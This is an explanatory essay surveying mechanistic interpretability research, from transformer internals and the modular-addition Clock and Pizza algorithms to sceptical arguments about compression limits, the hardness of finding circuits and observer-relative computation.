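# Can humans interpret the internals of very large neural networks?

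## What it means to interpret a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights and are trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain what neural networks compute internally. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this work as reverse-engineering, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

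Developers publish the weights of many models, so anyone can download these numbers and repeat every multiplication and addition that leads from a question to an answer. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that the weights and the architecture (the plan of how the parts connect) together fully specify what the network does on every possible input. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody they knew felt able to say, from such a complete description, how a network tells a cat from a dog or prefers one move in the board game Go to another. People understand the code that trains an image recogniser, which fits in fewer than 100 lines, but they lack an account of the trained network that is both true and much shorter than the network itself.

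### From tokens to a prediction

Most of today's chatbots use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers learned for it during training. Each layer then reads from these lists and adds to their values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running list the residual stream. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

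Each layer has an attention stage and then a feed-forward stage, also called an MLP. If h stands for the residual stream, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h (after attention) = h (from the previous layer) + Attention(h from the previous layer)

h (after the layer) = h (after attention) + MLP(h after attention)

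Both stages add to the stream without overwriting it. The final stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding, which is the list that represented the token at the start, and everything the components added. A researcher can calculate exactly how much each component contributed, but cannot tell from the sum why it added what it did, because each component works from the total that earlier components produced.

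Attention is the only stage that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a short list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a list called a key for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its token receives, and the shares add up to one. The head also computes a third list, called a value, for each of these tokens. It averages the values, weighted by the shares, and adds the result to the current token's stream after one more multiplication. Different weights determine where a head copies from and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

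Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that seem to specialise partly in completing names split into several tokens. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but after an opening quotation mark it splits into "R" and "alph". At the token "R", such a head attends to an earlier whole "Ralph" and raises the probability that the next token is "alph".

The feed-forward stage treats each token separately. Each of its neurons multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In the original transformer, this function turned any negative total into zero. The neuron's output is a single number, which is multiplied by a fixed list of numbers specific to that neuron and added back to the stream. A feed-forward stage typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has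 entries. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Elhage and colleagues use as their example of a large transformer, has 96 layers.

After the last layer, a final table of weights called the unembedding converts the stream at the last token into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Part of the prediction can come from a direct path between the embedding and the unembedding, which skips every layer. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often carries simple facts about pairs of tokens, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

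### Weights and activations

A network's weights are the same for every input, but its activations, the numbers in the stream, heads and neurons during a run, change with the input. An explanation derived from the weights can therefore hold for all inputs, while one based on activations has direct support only from the texts researchers have run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens, so any sample covers only a tiny fraction of them.

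Most published interpretations still rely on activations. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, notes that the field's standard methods need recordings from runs of the network, access to its internal states, or both. Early work by Elhage and colleagues shows both the appeal and the difficulty of interpreting weights directly. They took a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward stage, and multiplied its weights together until each number showed how much an earlier token A and a present token B raise the probability of a next token C. These tables let them explain mistakes that look baffling from the model's outputs alone. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its weights store separately which earlier token to attend to and which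 next token to favour. But one such table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. The team wrote that no algorithmic mystery remained, but also that there was "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". They left out feed-forward neurons because they had had much less success with them.

AI systems have since become good at working on weights directly, at least for small networks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems of this kind. One was to find the largest output that a six-layer network can produce on a given range, along with an input that produces it. Astra could write and run analysis programs and could run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything. It solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 whose answers depended only on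 the weights. Of its 243 failures, 228 came on problems whose answers depended on how the network responds to real data, such as photographs, which the weights do not contain and Astra never received.

Ahmed found a similar gap with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, after giving it the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no class names. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Claude correctly noticed that the output weights fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but misidentified the classes in every pair it interpreted, apparently because it had relied on the collection's familiar order. These were mostly single runs, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do show that an interpretation can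 identify a network's structure correctly but get its meaning wrong, and that this one would have looked convincing if Ahmed had not shuffled the outputs.

### A unit small enough to check by hand

A neuron with two inputs, x and y, a weight of 1 on each, and a bias of −1.5 fires when x + y − 1.5 is above zero.

| x | y | x + y − 1.5 | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
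| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

As long as both inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron computes AND. It fires when x and y are both on and does not fire otherwise. In the last row, x is 2 and y is 0, and the neuron fires even though only one input is on. Describing the neuron as "AND" is therefore accurate only if the description states the range of inputs it covers.

If a researcher could not see the weights and had recorded only the first four rows, "AND" would fit them, but so would "the smaller input is above one half", "the product of the inputs is above one half" and "the sum of the inputs is above 1.5". Only the last of these also fits the output for the input (2, 0). A researcher who could see the two weights and the bias would not need this experiment, because the formula gives the output for every input.

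A neuron in a language model may have thousands of inputs, but a description of it only needs to hold for the values that earlier layers can supply. If those layers only ever send 0 or 1, then "AND" is a good description of the neuron as the network uses it. Finding out whether they do requires examining the rest of the network, not just this neuron.

### Features, circuits and faithfulness

An interpretation is a claim, in terms a person can follow, about what a part of the network computes. "This neuron computes AND" is an interpretation, but it leaves out what the inputs x and y stand for. Researchers describe these in terms of features, which are the properties of the input or of the computation that a network is said to represent. A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many activations, and only sometimes to a single neuron. One hypothesis,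 called superposition, is that networks fit in more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap. Researchers use tools called sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features.

For Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation should predict that a concept is present, and changing the activation should change the behaviour connected with that concept. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind to separate the internal pattern that carries the information (the vehicle) from the thing in the world that the pattern is about (the content). A researcher who finds a direction that becomes active on French text has found a vehicle, whose content might be the French language, accented letters, or France.

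A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that is said to carry out a particular task, such as completing a name that has been split into parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes finding a circuit from interpreting what it computes. A researcher can find a circuit without knowing what algorithm it implements.

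Faithfulness is the degree to which an interpretation matches the computation that the network performs. An interpretation can match the network's outputs and still be unfaithful. A lookup table with four rows gives the same output as the little neuron for every input of 0s and 1s, but the neuron works by adding two numbers and comparing the total with a threshold. Researchers have not settled how close the match has to be, or at what level of detail. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Two researchers who disagree about whether an interpretation is faithful may therefore be applying different standards to the same evidence.

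### What "speculative" can mean

Critics often call interpretations speculative. The word covers at least three complaints, and evidence that answers one of them can leave the others untouched.

Sometimes the complaint about an interpretation is simply that nobody has tested it. A researcher collects the texts on which a neuron is most active, sees that they all concern baseball, and labels the neuron "baseball". To test this label, the researcher has to predict what the neuron will do on new texts, including awkward ones such as cricket reports or articles about bats in caves, and then check. The researcher also has to intervene, changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect on the output, because a network can carry information that it never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models encode linguistic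 properties that their task does not require.

An interpretation can pass its tests and still be speculative, because other interpretations may fit the same evidence. On the four rows of 0s and 1s, "AND" passed every test, and so did its rivals. Interventions have the same problem. If switching off a component impairs a behaviour, the component matters to that behaviour, but Hu and colleagues stress that the result may fit several accounts of what the component does. Later components also sometimes compensate for the loss, so the measured effect partly reflects their response. Researchers can distinguish between rival interpretations by testing a case where the predictions differ, such as the input (2, 0), or by proving that only one interpretation meets the stated criteria, a property called identifiability. Repeating tests on which all the rivals agree does not help.

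The remaining objection is that the interpretation depends on the observer rather than the network. Barez and colleagues give the example of calling a feature a "borzoi detector", where both the name and the level of detail may be subjective choices. One way to examine this objection is to have several people describe the same component independently, with different methods if possible, and compare what their descriptions predict rather than how they are worded. Varying the method matters because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the choice of measurement can change what a researcher sees. Two descriptions that make the same predictions for every input and every intervention differ only in vocabulary. If their predictions differ, the disagreement comes from missing evidence, and an experiment can settle it.

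Some dependence on the observer will remain after any such comparison, because people still choose the scale and purpose of the description. Williams and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one. This standard will not satisfy anyone who wants a single correct account of the network.

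### Three views of what is possible

Researchers who share this vocabulary still disagree about what interpreting a large language model can achieve. Some hold what Barez and colleagues call the ambitious view, that networks can be reverse-engineered and people can aim for a complete causal account of what they compute. Sceptics think interpretations of large models will remain speculative, however plausible they sound. Others, whose view is closest to what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic, think partial understanding is enough as long as someone has tested it for its intended use.

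## The case that networks can be reverse-engineered

Optimists argue that training builds structure into a network, and that researchers can find this structure and check by experiment whether they have described it correctly. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out this programme using InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They studied single neurons and the weights between them rather than looking for a simple explanation of the whole network, much as early microscope users turned from whole organisms to cells.

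"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) made three claims: that features are the basic units of a network, that the weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper called all three speculative and noted that one of the three claims in Theodor Schwann's 1839 statement of cell theory turned out to be badly wrong.

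Their best evidence concerned neurons that seemed to detect curves, each in one orientation. When the team generated images that made such a neuron fire reliably, the images contained curves. When they gradually rotated a photograph that activated one of these neurons, the neuron stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. The weights also fit this interpretation. Each detector drew on simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between them were arranged along a curve. The team then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. A mistaken account of the weights would probably have failed this test. The team conceded that they did not understand many of the smaller weights, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else.

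Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They also described a serious obstacle. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, that single connection has to serve 25 pairs of meanings. Researchers still disagree about how serious this problem is, and Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* has since defended the view in its title. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim, that the same circuits form across networks, anecdotal.

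### What counts as a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defended the programme on philosophical grounds in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand.

A network can generalise, or handle inputs that were not in its training data, only if it has picked up regularities in that data. Regularities make a shorter description possible, just as one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network that generalises has internal structure, and that an interpretation should describe this structure. Their argument supports the existence of the structure, but does not show that people will be able to understand it. They note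 themselves that a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

On one account, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability is valid if it has four properties. It must be *model-level*, explaining the network itself rather than the larger product around it, which may include search tools, several models or a particular way of choosing tokens. It must be *ontic*, referring to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions that predict its behaviour. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing every step from input to output. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a statement of purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. It must also be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

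Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose defining an explanation's faithfulness as how closely the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations.

### A transformer that adds on a circle

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a small transformer as evidence that networks learn real algorithms. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The transformer does addition modulo 113: it adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37.

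The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so at the start of training the network has no information about which numbers are larger or which are neighbours. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. It soon gave the right answers for those pairs, but it failed on the remaining 8,900 or so until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the network never received the answers to those pairs.

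Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats addition as rotation. On a clock, three hours after ten is one, because the hand goes past twelve and starts again. The network does the same on a dial with 113 positions. Its embedding turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many positions the hand moves when a goes up by one. The attention and feed-forward stages then combine the points for a and b according to the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

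cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network now has to give a score to every possible answer c. It uses one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step only requires multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c is the right answer.

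For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the number 100 moves the hand 14 × 100 = 1,400 positions, which leaves it at position 44 after twelve full turns. The number 50 alone would leave it at position 22, so together they move it to position 66. The answer 37 moves the hand 14 × 37 = 518 positions, which also leaves it at position 66, so 37 scores exactly 1.

The network uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. The table shows the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones, with the frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

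| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer scores exactly 1 at any of these frequencies. But with k = 14 alone, 45 would score within 0.002 of the right answer, and a little noise could put it ahead. Using five frequencies makes the gap wide. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later proved that the number of frequencies such networks need for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

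### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first analyzed the weights with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each. An arbitrary table of weights would normally contain all 56 frequencies possible here. The embedding contained only six of substantial size, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The same five appeared in the weights that lead from the neurons to the scores. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these last weights with an error of less than 0.55%.

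The activations matched as well. In the directions that the output weights use, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined activity. Most single neurons also had a clear role, since for 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation.

The team then tested whether the network used these waves through ablation, which means removing part of a computation, for instance by setting it to zero. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.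 They also replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, and accuracy did not change.

These results are strong because they come from different kinds of evidence and because the researchers could check every possible input. Later papers slightly overstate how completely the network has been explained. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the algorithm as completely understandable, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls it fully reverse-engineered. But the formulas fit 79 of the neurons less well, and a cleaned-up version that performs better than the network is an idealisation of it. The explanation also has a gap in the middle. The identities require multiplying a cosine of a by a cosine of b, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate where the network does this. They showed that the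 products are present in the neurons' activity, but not exactly how the neurons produce them. The explanation is therefore very good but not quite complete by the standard of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who demand a chain without gaps.

It did lead to a discovery about training. Judged by its answers to unseen pairs, the network seems to learn nothing useful for thousands of passes and then suddenly succeeds. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, so they could measure how well the unfinished network would do with those frequencies alone. This measure began to improve long before accuracy on unseen pairs did, revealing progress that the network's answers alone could not show. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. The sudden jump came afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks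 weights, removed the memorised answers.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can also solve the same problem in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every token received the same weight. This network also put the numbers on circles, but added them with a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

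The Clock depends on ordinary attention's ability to multiply information from one token by information from another. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two points, which amounts to finding their midpoint. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4, and 10 and 6. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area closest to that line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices. To get the answer, the network finds the pair of slices that contains the midpoint, which neurons can do using absolute values.

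The method has a weakness. The numbers 11 and 5 are opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 12 and 6, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 6. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. So the two algorithms give the same answers with different patterns of confidence, which Zhong and colleagues used to tell them apart.

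"The Clock and the Pizza" measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, on a scale where 0 means entirely and 1 means not at all. The network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The paper also compared the effect of a small change to the point for a with the effect of the same change to the point for b. If the network only uses the midpoint, the two effects must be the same. Their similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one. When the fixed-attention network was restricted to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle, the network failed at particular distances between a and b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The full network avoids most of these failures by combining several circles.

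Optimists can count this as a success for their method. Someone who had studied only Nanda and colleagues' network might have assumed that every transformer adds using the Clock algorithm. The predictions from that assumption failed for the second network, and a better account passed the same tests. The case also illustrates Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea of faithfulness, since the Clock would be a wrong explanation of the second network even though it gets every answer right. Zhong and colleagues could even switch networks from the Pizza to the Clock by increasing the share of ordinary attention, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

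The two explanations cover only some of the networks in the same experiments. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team mostly left for future work.

Researchers also disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues see them as two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and the network finds the answer where groups from several circles overlap. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of circuits and concludes that both kinds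 of network implement the same algorithm. Everyone in this dispute has access to every weight and every possible input. They disagree partly about how much detail an algorithm includes, and more measurements may not settle that.

The wider hope that one algorithm would cover many tasks has already had a setback. According to McCracken and colleagues, *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed a general method by which networks combine mathematical objects, including reorderings of a list. Stander and colleagues then found a different mechanism in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions. Olah and colleagues had said that their programme could continue without universality, but researchers would then have to start again with each important model.

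### From arithmetic to language

Modular addition is unusually easy to study because anyone can calculate every answer, and mathematicians already knew that sines and cosines suit the problem. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows how much this prior knowledge matters. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime number, found a dense mixture of frequencies, and suspected that the networks used a less interpretable algorithm. But writing numbers as powers of the same base turns multiplication into addition. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, which is 3⁵ because the exponents add. Once the numbers are arranged by exponent, a network that multiplies modulo 113 shows a few clean frequencies, as in modular addition.

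Optimists can take this as a reason to keep studying a network that looks like a mess. But the researchers knew which mathematical structure to try, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a network needs to compute to continue a legal argument or detect sarcasm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same kind of algorithm in three language models trained on general text, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, each with six to eight billion weights. They had the models add two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activations for a number formed a kind of helix, a line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with the values the helix predicts for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they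 inserted the real activations for that number. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

This is good evidence that GPT-J uses circles to add, but weaker evidence that it uses the whole Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find how the model combines two helices into one, which is also the step missing from the account of the small transformer. They also accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together, and it mattered less in Llama3.1-8B. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead explains arithmetic in language models as a collection of rules of thumb carried out by separate neurons. The paper classes one neuron, for example, as responding when the result lies between 4 and 6. Periodic neurons and rules of thumb could coexist, but an explanation of the whole calculation would have to show how much each contributes and why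 GPT-J gets about one in five of these sums wrong.

Addition is also a tiny part of what a language model does. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Researchers at Anthropic have since traced circuits in Claude, but tracing a few behaviours does not show that the rest of a model is equally readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the programme rests on an assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence like this, given enough time and good tools, while the weak form is limited to most of it. The principle would fail if large models relied heavily on "alien concepts" that matter to the computation but that no explanation could make clear to a person. Ayonrinde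 and Jaburi offer no argument for the principle and ask others to prove or refute it. Success with modular addition cannot settle the question, because the network used sines and cosines, which people already understood.

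## The case that interpretations stay speculative

Some sceptics reject Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism with arguments that would apply to any method, present or future. They say that a large model is too big to summarise, that its circuits are too hard to find, or that there is no fact about what a physical system computes. Other sceptics point to methods that gave convincing results and later failed a test. These failures count against present methods, but a better method might avoid them.

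### Too big to hold in mind

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, that a large model's behaviour is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for people to use. They say that people can only work with an explanation they can keep in mind, which is about a paragraph or less than a kilobyte, while the weights that store a model's abilities take up terabytes in today's most advanced models. They add that if a paragraph did capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller program could probably do the same job, and nobody would have needed the large model.

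A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 terabytes. A plain-text book is about a megabyte, so the weights are as long as 2 million books. Reading that many books at one a day would take almost 5,500 years.

File size overstates the difficulty of interpreting a network, because a large file can have a short description. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has many thousands of weights, but a programmer can write what it does in one line. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that this network is unnecessary once someone understands it. They quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

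Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way as a model, is a better measure of the model's complexity than file size. Rao (2025) uses it in *The Limits of AI Explainability* to prove that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from the model on some inputs. Suppose the shortest program that behaves like the model is a billion bits long. If a million-bit explanation matched the model on every input, it would be a shorter program with the same behavior, which is a contradiction. The theorem does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or whether they matter. It also treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model's outputs, so it is not directly about internals.

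Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also take the model's performance into account. They prove an inequality which, without its smaller terms, is:

length of the explanation + average surprise ≥ average complexity of the right output

Surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, and it is low when the model gives the right output a high probability. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. The inequality applies to completely faithful explanations, from which a fixed program can calculate the model's probabilities for any input. Anyone with such an explanation could store the right output compactly by giving shorter codes to likelier outputs. The explanation and the code together would amount to a program for the output, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest one. If the task is complex and the model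 is good at it, the code is short, so the explanation has to be long.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. But a program can always produce an output by storing it, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length. A one-page answer is only a few kilobytes long, so their inequality cannot rule out an explanation longer than that. The inequality is more restrictive for tasks with very long outputs.

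One reply to the compression argument is that an explanation can cover a single behaviour. Rao shows that explanations limited to some of a model's inputs can be much simpler and still accurate on those inputs. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the application. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and that the risks often arise in those cases. A partial explanation may well be enough to show why a model gave a particular answer, but it can't prove that the model will never do something dangerous.

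Another reply is that nobody has to keep the whole explanation in mind at once. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how people understand a computer chip in layers. Transistors form logic gates, gates form circuits that add single digits, and these circuits are part of a unit that does arithmetic when an instruction calls for it. An engineer working on the arithmetic unit can ignore the transistors and look them up if necessary. If every entry in such an explanation led to ten more detailed ones, a reader could reach any of a million entries from the top in six steps.

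This only works if people can describe each part without mentioning everything inside it. The chip's designers made sure they could, but training may not produce a network with such parts, and polysemantic neurons suggest that individual neurons often don't qualify. Researchers have to test whether a large model has suitable parts, because they can't infer this from its size. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) adds that networks should be easier to understand than living things, since they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

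Hendrycks and Hiscott object to attempts to explain a model by working up from its smallest parts, not to all research on internals. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracking every molecule, and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons.

### Too hard to search

A short explanation could exist but take too long to find. Many explanations begin with a circuit, and the number of possible circuits is enormous. A network with 512 neurons contains about 3 × 10^20 groups of ten. Testing them all at a million per second would take about ten million years.

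In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the problem are so hard that probably no method is always fast, even one that avoids trying every circuit. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of feed-forward layers. One version asks whether some circuit of at most a given size produces the same output as the whole network on one particular input. This is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Some versions belong to a class thought to be even harder. For many versions, even getting reliably close to the best answer is infeasible.

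Other versions of the problem are easy to solve. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. To find one, a researcher can list the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron makes the output wrong. By repeatedly halving the range, the researcher can find such a point among 512 neurons in nine tests, though the resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary. A researcher can also easily find what Adolfi and colleagues call gnostic neurons, which respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another, by running the network on both sets.

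The worst-case hardness results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that trained language models are among those networks. Training may produce structure that makes the search easier, and programs called SAT solvers often solve large NP-complete problems that come up in practice. Researchers can also ask an easier question or use what they know about the task, as Nanda and colleagues did when they looked for waves in their transformer's weights.

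A circuit that is hard to find may still be easy to check. If someone proposes a circuit for one input, a single run shows whether it gives the right output. But there may be far too many possible inputs to check a claim about all of them this way. The hardness results therefore give little reason to doubt that a circuit works on the inputs it was tested on, but more reason to doubt claims that it is the smallest possible circuit or that it works on untested inputs.

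### Computation in the eye of the observer

A more radical argument is that there is nothing for an interpretation to be right about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Putnam considered an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so an observer can use the label A for every state it is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for its states in the other three. Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just like a machine built to alternate between two states. With other labels, the same rock would match any other machine that works without input. The philosopher John Searle similarly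 argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If these arguments were correct, the claim that a transformer adds by rotating points on a circle would be no truer than the claim that it plays chess.

Chalmers replies that a computation also includes what would have happened in other circumstances. A machine that alternates between A and B will go to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. Putnam's labels only describe what the rock did during those seven minutes. If a gust of wind had moved the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state with no label. A real machine also has rules for states it does not reach on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

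This reply needs a further condition. Chalmers shows that a system with a reliable clock and a part that stays wherever it is set, such as a dial, satisfies these requirements for every machine without input. Allowing input helps, but a system that also records its inputs can still satisfy them too easily. In one of Chalmers's examples, a machine that always outputs zero would, if it had such a record and a dial, count as a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway.

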